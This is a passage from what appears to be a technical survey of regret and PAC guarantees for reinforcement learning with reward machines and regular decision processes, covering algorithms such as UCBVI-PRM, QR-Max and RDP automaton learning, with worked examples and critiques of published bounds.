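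The exact numbers look too low. The formulas count about 1/p steps for each turn of the ring, which makes sense only if the event occurs when the agent crosses out of $o_1$. But the agent must then return to $o_1$ before it can turn the ring again, so each further turn takes a round trip of $2/p=20$ steps. The longest journey then starts in $o_0$ and ends in $o_1$ with the ring in the opposite position. It takes ten round trips and one more crossing, or 210 steps. The restricted diameters become 50 at $o_1$ and 30 at $o_0$. The conclusion still holds, because $D^\times$ grows with Q and the restricted diameters do not.

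With the published numbers, $\sqrt{c_M}$ is about six times smaller than $\sqrt S\,D^\times$, and with the corrected ones about five times. This is in addition to the factor of Q that UCRL-RM-L1 already saves over UCRL2. Bourel and colleagues conclude that the total saving can reach $Q^2$ when the restricted diameters are about $D^\times/Q$, or $Q^{3/2}$ when T is very large.

This conclusion is based only on the $c_M$ term. The other term, $D^\times\sqrt{T\log(T/\delta)}$, comes from the randomness of the agent's moves and contains the full diameter. If the environment is fixed and the rings get longer, this term eventually becomes the larger one, and the saving then grows in proportion to $Q$ instead of $Q^2$.

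The 2023 paper also tabulates the leading factors for RiverSwim, a standard chain of states in which the agent swims against a current. The task is to touch the two ends in turn, so the machine has two states. For a river of 100 states, the table gives 120,746 for UCRL2 and 8,596 for UCRL-RM-L1, a ratio of 14. But the paper also says that the restricted diameters are close to $D^\times$ here, which would make the ratio about 2. The figure of 8,596 is also too small to fit the definition, because the agent moves at most one state per step, so every restricted diameter is at least 99 and the factor is at least 14,000.

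A second table covers a machine with several loops, one of which varies in length from 4 to 12 states. As that loop grows, the factor for UCRL2 rises from 20,339 to 47,090, while the factor for UCRL-RM-L1 rises only from 468 to 600. The exact values may have the same problem as those for the river, but the trend matches the theory.

### A lower bound without Q

For ordinary MDPs, Jaksch and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have regret below order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in every case. This theorem does not imply a lower bound of $\sqrt{D^\times SQAT}$ for reward machines, even though the product has SQ states, because the hard MDPs used in its proof are not product processes. Those MDPs contain one slightly better action among many state-action pairs that otherwise look alike, so the agent has to test them all. In a product process, an action that moves the robot in a better direction in one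 machine state moves it the same way in all the others, so the agent has about SA possibilities to test rather than SQA.

Bourel and colleagues therefore build a new family of hard cases, with an environment and a machine designed together.

1. Most of the environment is a tree. The agent walks from the root to a leaf of its choice and picks an action there. The number of combinations of leaf and action is of order SA.

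2. The action leads to one of two waiting rooms, A or B, with probability 1/2 each. For one secret combination, the probability of A is slightly higher. The agent stays in the room for about $D^\times/(6Q)$ steps on average and then returns to the root.

3. The machine has two loops of about Q/2 states that share a start state. If the machine is in the start state when the agent leaves room A, it enters the good loop, where every step in a waiting room earns 1. If the agent leaves room B, the machine enters the bad loop, where it earns nothing.

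4. Each later return to the root moves the machine one place along its loop, whichever room the agent was in. The agent's choices have no effect on reward until the machine is back at the start.

One choice therefore determines the rewards for a number of steps proportional to $D^\times$, and the agent makes on the order of $T/D^\times$ such choices in T steps. This is a multi-armed bandit with about SA arms. Its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{SA\cdot T/D^\times}$ choices, each worth about $D^\times$, so

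$$\text{Regret}(T)\;\ge\;c\,D^\times\sqrt{\frac{SAT}{D^\times}}\;=\;c\,\sqrt{D^\times SAT}$$

for some constant c. The theorem needs $T\ge D^\times SA$ and a diameter that is large enough for the tree and the loops. It holds even if the agent knows the machine and all its rewards. It is also consistent with the upper bounds based on restricted diameters, because in these hard cases the restricted diameters are about as large as $D^\times$.

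### The gap between the bounds

For deterministic machines, UCRL-RM-B has a worst-case upper bound of order $D^\times\sqrt{\Gamma SAT}$, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of possible outcomes of an action. This is $\sqrt{D^\times\Gamma}$ times the lower bound. If the coffee robot's $D^\times$ were 50, the gap would be a factor of about 12. Neither bound depends on Q except through $D^\times$, so the gap is mostly one already known from ordinary MDPs.

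For ordinary MDPs, Fruit and colleagues partly close the gap between the upper and lower regret bounds. Their better analysis of UCRL2B improves its bound from $D\sqrt{\Gamma SAT}$ to $\sqrt{D\Gamma SAT}$. Bourel and colleagues think the same improvement may carry over to UCRL-PRM-B. For deterministic machines, that would leave a gap of $\sqrt\Gamma$, or about 1.7 for the coffee robot.

Removing the $\Gamma$ is harder. Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, reach the optimal $\sqrt{DSAT}$ for ordinary MDPs. Bourel and colleagues leave this algorithm out of their comparison because it has no efficient implementation. In theory, running it on the product without using the product's structure would give regret of order $\sqrt{D^\times QSAT}$, which is below the worst-case bound for UCRL-RM-B whenever $Q$ is smaller than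 $D^\times\Gamma$. But the theorem applies only after a very large number of steps, more than $10^{50}$ for an MDP with ten states, two actions and a diameter of 10.

Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, aim for the same rate with a tractable algorithm. According to Bourel and colleagues, the algorithm's regret bound has an additional term of order $S^{5/2}T^{9/20}$. In the same small MDP, this term is larger than the main term until about $10^{27}$ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

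The gap is wider for probabilistic machines. The upper bound for these machines includes the regret from learning $\tau$, but the hard cases in the lower bound use deterministic machines, which have nothing random to learn. Bourel and colleagues say the lower bound is probably loose here, and that a worst case with a probabilistic machine would be much harder to construct.

All these results also require the machine's state to be visible. The laundry robot needs a signal showing whether the washing machine has really started, since the robot's position and the label do not reveal this. Bourel and colleagues leave efficient algorithms for a hidden machine state to future work. According to the 2023 paper, achieving regret that grows more slowly than T may then require further assumptions, such as that only one machine fits the task, which could be too strong for some applications.

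## Regret and PAC proofs for episodic and discounted tasks when the machine's state is visible

Going down from cell (4,5) takes the robot to (4,4) whatever it is carrying, so an algorithm can keep one set of movement counts for all machine states. UCRL-PRM does this in tasks that never restart, and two other algorithms do it in tasks that restart or discount later rewards. UCBVI-PRM, by Lin and Zhang, is for episodic tasks and must be given the reward machine in advance. Its regret bound depends only logarithmically on the number of machine states, Q. QR-Max, which Trapasso and colleagues first posted in December 2025, is for discounted tasks. It observes the machine's state but has to learn the machine's rules, and Q adds to the number of samples it must collect instead of multiplying it.

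### UCBVI-PRM and the function W

In Lin and Zhang's example, a warehouse robot has to fetch an item and deliver it. When the robot arrives, the item is ready with probability 0.8, and the delivery point is free with probability 0.9. Otherwise the robot has to wait. It knows these probabilities, so it only has to learn where its moves lead.

UCBVI on the product process ignores this knowledge. Its exploration bonus covers the error in the estimated average value of the next pair of cell and machine state, as if both halves of the pair were uncertain. Lin and Zhang separate the halves with a function W:

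$$W_h(q,s,a,s')=\sum_{q'}\tau(q'|q,L(s,a,s'))\,V_h(s',q').$$

W is the expected value after the robot reaches cell s' but before the machine updates its state. Suppose that at the pickup cell the robot gets the item with probability 0.8 and otherwise has to wait. If the value is 0.9 when it gets the item and 0.7 when it has to wait, then W is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.7=0.86$.

Write P for the product's transition probabilities and $\hat P=\hat p\,\tau$ for the agent's estimate of them. Since $\tau$ is exact, it factors out of the error:

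$$\sum_{s',q'}\big(\hat P-P\big)(s',q'|s,q,a)\,V(s',q')=\sum_{s'}\big(\hat p-p\big)(s'|s,a)\,W(q,s,a,s').$$

The right-hand side contains only the errors in the movement probabilities, and every visit to (s,a) helps reduce them, whatever state the machine is in. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Estimate $\hat p(\cdot|s,a)$ from all visits to the cell and action.

2. Multiply $\hat p$ by the known $\tau$ to get a model of the product, and compute the expected rewards from the same two ingredients.

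3. Work backwards from the end of the episode and give each combination of cell, machine state and action an optimistic value. The main part of the bonus is
$$\sqrt{\frac{8\,\iota\,\operatorname{Var}_{s'\sim\hat p}\,W(q,s,a,s')}{N(s,a)}},\qquad \iota=\ln\frac{6QSAT}{\delta}.$$
Cap the value at H and at the value from the previous episode. Combinations with an untried cell and action get H.

4. Follow the policy that looks best for one episode, then repeat.

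The bonus has three smaller parts, which account for rare outcomes, the error in the expected reward, and the agent's use of its own optimistic values to compute the variance, since it does not know the true values.

Using W also makes the bonus smaller. Suppose the move onto the pickup cell never fails. The value of the next pair is still random, with a standard deviation of 0.08, because the item may not be ready. But W has no variance, so the main part of the bonus is zero. Lin and Zhang prove that the variance of W is never larger than the variance of V, because W averages out the machine's randomness.

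### How Q drops out of the leading term

The main part of the regret comes from summing the bonuses over all steps. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_t\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t(W)}{n_t}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum_t\operatorname{Var}_t(W)}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\sum_t\frac1{n_t}}.$$

The variance of W under the first root is at most the variance of V. Along one episode, the variances of V add up on average to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most $H^2$. Over K episodes this gives about $KH^2=HT$. Each pair of cell and action contributes $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$, or about $\ln T$, to the sum under the second root, so that sum is about $SA\ln T$. Multiplying the two roots gives $\sqrt{HSAT}$ up to logarithms. Separate counts for each machine state would put SQA counters under the second root and give $\sqrt{HSQAT}$.

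Q remains only in $\iota$. The confidence intervals have to hold for the function W of every machine state at once, and a union bound over Q statements costs a term $\ln Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the full bound is

$$\text{Regret}(K)\;\le\;72\,\iota\sqrt{HSAT}\;+\;2500\,H^2S^2A^{3/2}\iota^2\;+\;4H\sqrt{T\iota}.$$

The leading term is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Lin and Zhang credit the matching lower bound of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ to Bourel and colleagues. This bound also follows from the lower bound for ordinary episodic MDPs, because a Markovian reward is a reward machine with one state.

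Lin and Zhang state in their conference slides that ordinary algorithms applied to the product process do worse by a factor of $\sqrt Q$. The guarantees do differ by this factor, but the lower bound they cite for those algorithms is for general MDPs and does not carry over to product processes. It therefore does not show that UCBVI must lose a factor of $\sqrt Q$ on a real reward machine.

### How long the leading term takes to dominate

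Lin and Zhang's result that the regret is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ holds when $SA\ge H$ and $T\ge H^3S^3A^2$. For the coffee robot with 50-step episodes, the second condition is

$$T\;\ge\;50^3\times108^3\times4^2\;\approx\;2.5\times10^{12}.$$

At one move per second, 2.5 trillion steps take about 80,000 years. This calculation leaves out the constants. With the constants included and $\delta=0.05$, the second term of the bound is larger than the first until about $10^{19}$ steps. The whole bound is larger than $T$, and therefore vacuous, until about $10^{15}$ steps.

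Long starting phases are common in this part of the theory. For ordinary MDPs in which an episode earns at most 1 in total, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{SAK}+S^8A^3$. It does not depend on the length of the episodes, but on the robot's 108-cell grid the second term is about $10^{18}$. An earlier bound that they list for comparison, $\sqrt{SAK\log H}+S^2A\log H$, is far more useful at this scale. Its leading term exceeds the second after about 20 million episodes, compared with 50 billion for UCBVI-PRM. If its technique also worked for known reward machines, the starting phase would be about 2,500 times shorter than UCBVI-PRM's.

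### Large machines are easy to learn with and hard to plan with

Since Q enters only through a logarithm, the machine can be very large. In the extreme case, each machine state stores a complete history, which is enough to represent any history-dependent reward. Such a machine has up to about $S^HA^{H-1}$ states. The logarithm of this number is about $H\ln(SA)$, so the leading term grows by a factor of about H.

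For the coffee robot, $\ln Q$ rises from 1.6 to about 302. At 2.5 trillion steps, $\iota$ rises from 41 to about 341, and the leading term grows roughly eightfold. Even this estimate is pessimistic, because the proof combines two logarithms into the factor $\iota$, and the one from summing $1/n_t$ does not depend on Q. For very large T, the growth should therefore be closer to $\sqrt H$. This result is the regret counterpart of the earlier one on exploring before the reward is known.

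To plan, UCBVI-PRM keeps a value for every combination of step, cell, machine state and action, and recomputes the whole table as data come in. For the errand, the table has $50\times108\times5\times4=108{,}000$ entries. If the machine states were histories, the table would be too large for any computer to store. Lin and Zhang replan less often by waiting until counts have doubled, but this doesn't shrink the table.

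Some rewards have a short description, but no small finite machine can represent them. In an example from the first section, the robot gets a reward at the office only if it has visited the coffee machine and the mail room equally often. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) handles such tasks by adding counters to a reward machine. An event can raise or lower a counter, and the machine's next move may depend on whether each counter is zero. For the office task, one counter can hold the difference between the two visit counts, and two machine states record which count is larger.

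A fixed episode length bounds the counters, so the automaton unrolls into an ordinary reward machine. With 50 steps, the difference lies between −50 and 50, which gives at most 101 machine states. $\iota$ is then 44, compared with 41 for the five-state errand, so the agent needs only slightly more experience, but the planning table is 20 times larger.

The gap widens quickly with more counters. In one of Bester and colleagues' tasks, the agent collects mail, makes one coffee for each item, and delivers everything. Their automaton has three non-terminal states and two counters, so if each counter can reach 50, there are $3\times51^2=7{,}803$ configurations. A machine of this size would raise $\iota$ by about 18% but enlarge the planning table about 1,560-fold, to 169 million entries.

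Bester and colleagues' own algorithm, counterfactual Q-learning, needs a similar amount of computation. After every real move, it works out what the reward and the next configuration would have been from every possible configuration, and updates a value for each. They prove that it converges to an optimal policy in the limit, but give no bound on how long this takes. They note that an implementation can save work by looping only over counter values that have already occurred.

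*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to a reward machine. A stack is a list that the machine can read and change only at the top. In the paper's example, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and return by exactly the route it came. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in and takes the moves off in reverse order on the way out.

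Up to 20 moves in four directions give about 1.5 trillion possible stacks. This adds only 28 to the logarithm, but a policy that can depend on the whole stack needs a table with a row for each one. Varricchione and colleagues prove that such tables can grow exponentially with episode length.

Replacing the stack with counters does not help in this kind of task. The proof uses strings of zeros and ones that the agent must repeat backwards after a marker. Each of the $2^m$ strings of length $m$ requires a different continuation, so the machine must be in a different configuration for each one when the marker arrives. The argument applies to any form of memory.

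Varricchione and colleagues therefore also study policies that see only the top $k$ symbols of the stack. In the maze, $k=1$ is enough because the top symbol determines the next step back, so the agent has to distinguish only five cases: four symbols and the empty stack. Their test for whether a chosen $k$ is large enough starts by solving the full problem, with the stack bounded by the episode length. The chosen $k$ is large enough if all states with the same cell, machine state and top $k$ symbols also have the same value and the same best actions.

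This test requires solving the exponentially large problem that the shorter policy was supposed to avoid. It is also stricter than necessary, because it would be enough for two routes that end in the same move to share a best next action. With discounting, a long way back is worth less than a short one, so two such routes can fail the test even when they share that action.

The exploration proofs do not cover agents that see only the top of the stack. When the machine removes the top symbol, it exposes one that was hidden from the agent, so the agent's observations no longer form an MDP.

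### QR-Max and its two thresholds

QR-Max does without knowledge of the machine's rules. As in the first section, Trapasso and colleagues let the machine read the new cell directly, so the model has two factors:

$$P(s',q'|s,q,a)=P(s'|s,a)\cdot P(q'|q,s').$$

The reward splits in the same way into $R_E(s,a,s')$, which depends only on the environment's transition, and $R_A(q,s',q')$, which depends on the machine's transition. QR-Max adapts R-Max to this model.

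1. **Count moves.** Count the visits to each cell and action, whatever the machine state. After $t_E$ visits, mark the pair as known and estimate its transitions and rewards.

2. **Count reactions.** Count how often the robot has entered each cell $s'$ while the machine was in state q. After $t_Q$ times, mark the machine's reaction to $s'$ in state q as known. If the machine is deterministic, $t_Q=1$ is enough.

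3. **Plan.** Whenever a count reaches its threshold, run value iteration on the product. Update the value of (s,q,a) only if the move (s,a) is known and the reaction in state q is known for every next cell the agent has seen after that move. All other values stay at $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any policy could earn.

4. **Act.** Always take the action with the highest value.

Sharing works differently here than in UCBVI-PRM. When the robot first picks up coffee, it already knows how to move around in the state COFFEE, but it still has to enter the office and the mail room once each in that state to learn what happens.

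### The PAC bound and the count of samples

Let

$$U=SA\,t_E+SQ\,t_Q$$

be the total number of visits needed to make everything known. Trapasso and colleagues prove that if the thresholds are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, QR-Max's policy is more than $\varepsilon$ worse than optimal on at most about

$$\frac{H_\gamma\,U}{p}\,\log\frac U\delta$$

steps, where $H_\gamma=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{2R_{\max}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$ is the number of steps after which discounting makes further rewards negligible, and $p=\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/(2R_{\max})$.

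The proof uses the same R-Max argument as the ω-PAC proof. A policy that is more than $\varepsilon$ below optimal reaches an unknown move or reaction within $H_\gamma$ steps with probability at least $p$, and such visits can happen at most $U$ times. The factored model affects only $U$, because the error of the combined estimate is at most the sum of the errors of its two factors.

In their experiments, Trapasso and colleagues use $t_E=39$ and $t_Q=1$. For the coffee-and-mail errand, with 108 cells, 4 actions and 5 machine states, this gives

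$$U=108\times4\times39+108\times5\times1=16{,}848+540=17{,}388.$$

R-Max on the product needs 39 visits to each of the 2,160 combinations of cell, machine state and action, or 84,240 in total. QR-Max needs about a fifth of that. (Without the state DONE, where the episode is over, the numbers are 17,280 and 67,392.)

The saving is smaller if the reward machine is probabilistic. For example, if the coffee machine sometimes fails, a single observation no longer reveals the rule. If $t_Q$ is also 39, U rises to 37,908, which is still less than half the number for the product.

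### Sharing counts does not bring the agent to rare machine states

U is the number of useful visits and does not include the steps between them. When $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the maximum reward is 1, $H_\gamma$ is 53 and p is 0.005, so the bound allows 10,600 steps for each useful visit.

Some of this is unavoidable. QR-Max can learn from a single visit that the office gives a reward in the state BOTH, but the robot has to arrive there with coffee and mail. If the machine advances only after a run of rare events, as in an example from the previous section, even an agent that has learned the environment perfectly has to wait for those events to occur.

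Optimism also adds exploration, because an untested reaction keeps the value $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma=0.9$, while the errand's reward is 1. So when the robot first has both items, it prefers an untested cell within about 20 steps to an office already known to give the reward. It will try many of the 108 cells in the state BOTH before it settles on delivering the items. UCBVI-PRM avoids this because it can work out what every event does in BOTH without having visited that state.

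The variant QR-MaxRM is also given the machine's rules. After each real move, it computes how the machine would have reacted in every other state and updates the model for those states too. In U, this removes the need for at most the 540 visits used to learn the machine's reactions, or 3% of the total. The larger benefit should be that the agent can learn about a machine state without reaching it.

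Trapasso and colleagues write that QR-MaxRM applies the same updates to simulated experience as to real experience. Before relying on the algorithm, it is worth checking whether these updates include the movement counts. If they do, one real move in the five-state errand counts five times, and a pair becomes known after 8 real visits instead of 39. The extra copies add no information about where moves lead. The PAC theorem is for QR-Max and assumes independent samples, so it would not cover this case.

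### The thresholds that the proof requires

Trapasso and colleagues chose the threshold of 39 by experiment. The proof needs a threshold set by the formula in their appendix. For the robot's grid with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, that formula gives about 27 million visits to each cell-action pair, mostly because the estimated transition probabilities must be accurate across all 108 possible next cells.

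Even that many visits seems too few. The paper's main text limits how large the errors may be, but with the accuracy from the appendix they add up to $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, which is $5\varepsilon$ for $\gamma=0.9$. Correcting this takes about 25 times as many visits. The correction changes the threshold but not the form of U, so the comparison with the product still holds. However, the guarantee does not apply to the algorithm at the setting Trapasso and colleagues tested.

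Discounting also makes the guarantee less meaningful for long tasks. At $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 that is 22 steps away is worth less than 0.1. If the errand takes longer than that, a robot that stays at its starting point forever is within $\varepsilon=0.1$ of optimal at every step. For a 40-step errand, the bound rules this out only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.015, and the required number of visits grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

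### Continuous observations

Bucket-QR-Max extends QR-Max to robots that observe continuous quantities, such as exact coordinates. It groups observations into buckets using SimHash, which draws random planes and records which side of each plane an observation lies on. Observations with the same record share a bucket, and QR-Max runs on buckets instead of cells.

The PAC bound carries over, with the number of buckets in place of S, only if all observations in a bucket are close together and rewards and transitions change gradually from one observation to the next. SimHash does not guarantee the first condition. Trapasso and colleagues say that more planes make distant observations less likely to share a bucket, but in the standard form of SimHash all planes pass through the origin, so the points (1,1) and (5,5) share a bucket however many planes there are.

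Buckets can also make a deterministic machine look random to the agent. If the edge of the coffee area runs through a bucket, entering that bucket sometimes changes the machine's state and sometimes does not. With $t_Q=1$, the agent would treat the first outcome it saw as the rule.

### Is it reasonable to assume a known machine?

| Algorithm | What it knows about the machine | What it sees | Guarantee |
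|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI on the product | rewards only | cell, machine state | regret of order $\sqrt{HSQAT}$ for large T |
| UCBVI-PRM | rules, probabilities and rewards | cell, machine state, events | regret of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ for large T |
| Counterfactual Q-learning | rules and rewards, including counters | cell, machine state, counters, events | optimal in the limit |
| R-Max on the product | nothing | cell, machine state, reward | PAC, with $SQA\,t$ visits to collect |
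| QR-Max | nothing | cell, machine state, reward | PAC, with $SA\,t_E+SQ\,t_Q$ visits to collect |
| QR-MaxRM | rules | cell, machine state, reward | no theorem of its own |
| Bucket-QR-Max | nothing | continuous observation, machine state, reward | PAC if buckets are small and the environment is smooth |

Like Azar and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues study ordinary MDPs and assume the reward is known. The assumption makes little difference there, but it removes much more of the learning problem when the reward depends on history, as in the keypad example.

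The assumption is most convincing when the reward starts as a written specification, such as a temporal-logic formula. The agent may know that getting coffee and then going to the office earns a reward without knowing where the coffee machine is. Lin and Zhang formally give the agent the labelling function, but UCBVI-PRM uses labels only for moves the agent has already made, so observing each label once would be enough.

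Probabilities are harder to justify. Lin and Zhang suggest that they come from past experience, as with the 80% chance that the item is ready. UCBVI-PRM keeps no counts for the machine, so it never corrects a wrong probability. Suppose a robot can try only one of two shelves per episode. The designer believes that the near shelf has the item 80% of the time and the far shelf 70%, but the near shelf's true rate has dropped to 50%. The robot goes to the near shelf in every episode and loses 0.2 on average each time, so its regret grows in proportion to K. UCRL-PRM estimates the machine's probabilities, so its estimate for the near shelf would eventually approach the true rate.

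Large machines are also easy to get wrong. Bester and colleagues report that they needed complex algorithms to generate the reward machines for their counting tasks, and that such machines are hard to check. Their automata with counters are much smaller. They also built an automaton from a formal description that ChatGPT had translated from plain language, but only for the simple task of delivering one item of mail without breaking anything. If the machine is wrong, UCBVI-PRM's guarantee still holds, but it applies to the task the machine describes rather than the intended one.

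QR-Max avoids these risks by learning the rules from its observations. But it needs access to the machine's state, and in most software a program that runs the machine provides that state, so whoever wrote the program could give the agent the rules. Observing the state without knowing the rules is more natural when the state belongs to a physical device, such as a washing machine with a status light, or to a system that someone else built.

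## Proofs for a hidden machine: when its states can be learned from experience

Without a display, the robot sees only its cell and its reward, and must learn from experience which facts about the past matter. Sometimes a polynomial number of steps is enough. The number depends on how often exploration reaches each hidden state and how differently those states behave. An agent that always avoids one action may never find out which of two machines it is facing.

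### Regular decision processes

Brafman and De Giacomo introduced the usual model for this problem, the regular decision process (RDP), in 2019. In an RDP, a finite automaton reads every action and observation. Its current state and the agent's next action determine the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The agent sees the observations and rewards, but not the automaton's state or rules.

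A deterministic reward machine with a hidden state fits this model if the automaton's states are the pairs of the product process. For the coffee-and-mail errand, Q, the number of automaton states, is then up to 540 instead of 5.

An RDP can also have dynamics that depend on the past. Cipollone, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, use the example of three rooms on a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The agent can infer only one of four things from its history: there is no cookie, the cookie is equally likely to be in either room, it is in the blue room, or it is in the green room. The automaton has to remember only which of these holds and where the agent is.

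Some hidden randomness is harder to summarise. Suppose the coffee machine silently fails one time in ten. The robot has coffee with probability 0.9 after one visit, 0.99 after two, 0.999 after three, and so on, so no finite automaton can track these probabilities exactly. The general model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent's "belief" is a probability for each hidden state. Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo (2022) prove in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* that if only finitely many beliefs can occur, they can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP. A probabilistic reward machine with a hidden state may or may not meet this condition.

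### A grid with enemies

*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) gave the first polynomial guarantee for learning RDPs. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid with two rows and m columns. Each column has one enemy, and at every step the agent chooses which row to enter in the next column. It receives a reward of 1 if it avoids the enemy. After the last column, it starts again at the first.

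The enemy in column i is in the top row with one of two probabilities, $p_i^0$ or $p_i^1$. Each enemy starts with its $p_i^0$, and every time the agent hits an enemy, they all switch to their other probability. The agent sees its cell and whether an enemy is there. To choose well, it has to know whether the number of hits so far is even or odd, so the hidden automaton has 2m states, one for each combination of column and parity.

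Three parameters describe how hard such an automaton is to learn by acting at random:

- The **reachability** $\rho$ is the probability of reaching the hardest state to reach. More exactly, it is the smallest non-zero probability with which random actions lead from the start to a given state within Q steps.
- The **distinguishability** $\mu$ measures how clearly states differ. For two histories that end in different states, find the continuation whose probability under random actions differs most between them. $\mu$ is the smallest such difference over all pairs.
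- The **degree of determinism** $\eta$ is the smallest non-zero probability of any observation after any action.

Suppose the grid has ten columns, and the two probabilities in each column are 0.6 and 0.4. An agent that picks rows at random hits an enemy half the time, so after the first column both parities are equally likely. Therefore $\rho$ is at least 1/2, however long the grid is. The value of $\eta$ is 0.4, and $\mu$ is 0.1 because the agent goes to the top row with probability 1/2 and the chance of meeting an enemy there differs by 0.2 between the parities.

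### Learning the automaton from random episodes

If the designer knows an upper limit on Q, the algorithm works as follows.

1. **Explore at random.** At each step, end the episode with probability $1/(10Q+1)$ and otherwise take a random action. At least 90% of episodes then last Q steps or more, which is long enough to reach every state.

2. **Grow an automaton.** Start with one state for the empty history. For each combination of action, observation and reward that can follow a known state, create a candidate state, and collect everything that happened after it in the recorded episodes. If these continuations have nearly the same frequencies as those of a known state, merge the two. If they differ from those of every known state, add the candidate as a new state.

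3. **Build an MDP.** Its states are the automaton's states. The frequencies in the data give its transition probabilities and rewards, once the algorithm divides out the probabilities of the random actions.

4. **Solve it.** Value iteration finds a good action for each automaton state. To act, the agent runs the automaton on its own history and looks up the action for the current state.

Merging lets the algorithm pool data from different histories. If the grid has 50 columns, each sequence of 50 observations has a probability of at most $0.6^{50}$, or about one in 120 billion, so the agent cannot learn from repetitions of the same history. But about half of all histories of that length have an even number of hits, and after merging, they all add to the same counts. Ronca and De Giacomo point out that an earlier method by Abadi and Brafman compares single histories and can therefore need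 exponentially many episodes.

Let $|\Sigma|$ be the number of combinations of action, observation and reward that can occur. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of episodes is

$$\frac{AQ|\Sigma|}{\rho\,\eta}\left(\frac{1}{\mu^2}+\frac{Q^2|\Sigma|^2A^2R_{\max}^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

(Ronca and De Giacomo give this as the number of steps. Their proof counts episodes, and an episode lasts about 10Q steps on average, so the number of steps should be larger by that factor.)

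The term with $1/\mu^2$ is the number of episodes needed to tell the states apart, and the other term is the number needed to estimate the probabilities well enough to plan. On the ten-column grid, Q is 20 and $|\Sigma|$ is 40, so telling the states apart takes about 800,000 episodes, ignoring constants. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the planning term is about $2\times10^{18}$.

If the designer does not know an upper limit on Q, the algorithm assumes one state, then two, and so on, collecting new data each time. The bound is still polynomial, but it now contains $(1-\gamma)^{-30}\varepsilon^{-10}$, which is $10^{40}$ for the same values.

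A polynomial in $1/\rho$ can also grow exponentially with the length of the task. On the keypad with a secret code of 20 presses, random presses open the door with probability $2^{-20}$, so the reachability of the state OPEN is about one in a million. The parameter $\mu$ is about as small, because a correct start and a wrong start lead to different outcomes only if all the remaining presses are right. The factor $1/(\rho\mu^2)$ alone is then about $10^{18}$, far more than the roughly one million attempts needed to try every code.

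### Exploring with a half-learned automaton

Some of this difficulty comes from acting at random. The keypad's display lets a systematic agent open the door within 21 episodes, but random presses open it no more often with the display than without it.

Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo therefore use the automaton for exploration before it is complete. They distinguish "safe" states, which the algorithm has confirmed and will not change, from candidate states at the edge of the known part. The agent can already run an ordinary algorithm such as R-Max on the safe states, which could take it straight to the edge. This would be the systematic search in the example of the keypad with a display.

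This works because of how Ronca and colleagues define a Markov abstraction. It maps histories to a finite set of states, and two histories may share a state only if every action has the same consequences after both. If the agent's policy also depends only on that state, everything that follows the two histories has the same probabilities, so merging them remains valid when the agent stops acting at random. The combined method has a PAC guarantee whenever the automaton learner and the MDP algorithm each have one. Without the display, the method cannot help, because the agent could not learn from the state of the safe that its first press was right.

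### Noisy parity and what it rules out

Ronca and De Giacomo describe an RDP by seven numbers: $A$, $1/(1-\gamma)$, $R_{\max}$, $Q$, $1/\rho$, $1/\mu$ and $1/\eta$. They prove that if noisy parity functions are hard to learn, no algorithm can be polynomial in only some of these numbers.

A parity function is defined by a secret subset of positions in a string of m bits. Its value is 1 if the bits at those positions contain an odd number of ones. If the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, for example, the string 10110 has value 1. A learner sees random strings together with their values and has to find the subset. This is easy if the values are correct, because each example gives a linear equation and slightly more than m examples usually determine the subset. If each value is wrong with a fixed probability, such as 10%, nobody knows a polynomial-time method, and the assumption that none exists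 is standard in cryptography.

In the RDP version of this problem, the agent sees m random bits and then has to guess the parity. The automaton only has to track the parity so far, so two states per position are enough. But the two possible states after the first bit are almost impossible to tell apart, because any particular continuation has a tiny probability. An algorithm that was polynomial in everything except $1/\mu$ would therefore solve noisy parity.

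The construction in the paper's appendix needs a small repair. It rewards the agent for guessing the true parity, so the reward would reveal that parity and remove the noise. Rewarding the agent instead for matching the noisy observation avoids this.

The theorem is about computation as well as experience. For 100 bits and 10% noise, a few hundred examples contain enough information to identify the secret subset, but the obvious way to find it is to check all $2^{100}$ subsets. The hardness assumption therefore rules out fast computation, but it does not show that an agent with unlimited computing power would need much exploration.

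For $\rho$ and $\eta$, the proof uses simple environments with a rare state in which the agent has to choose the right action. These environments count as hard because Ronca and De Giacomo require the policy to be nearly optimal after every history, however unlikely. If the policy only had to do well on average from the start, the agent could ignore those rare states.

### Learning from recorded episodes

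For offline learning, where the agent has only recorded episodes, Cipollone and colleagues developed RegORL, which learns episodic RDPs in three stages.

1. Build an automaton from half of the episodes, one time step after another. Merge two histories of the same length if what follows them looks the same.

2. Run this automaton on the other half, and replace every observation with the automaton's state at that point.

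3. The converted episodes look as if they came from an MDP. Give them to any offline algorithm for MDPs.

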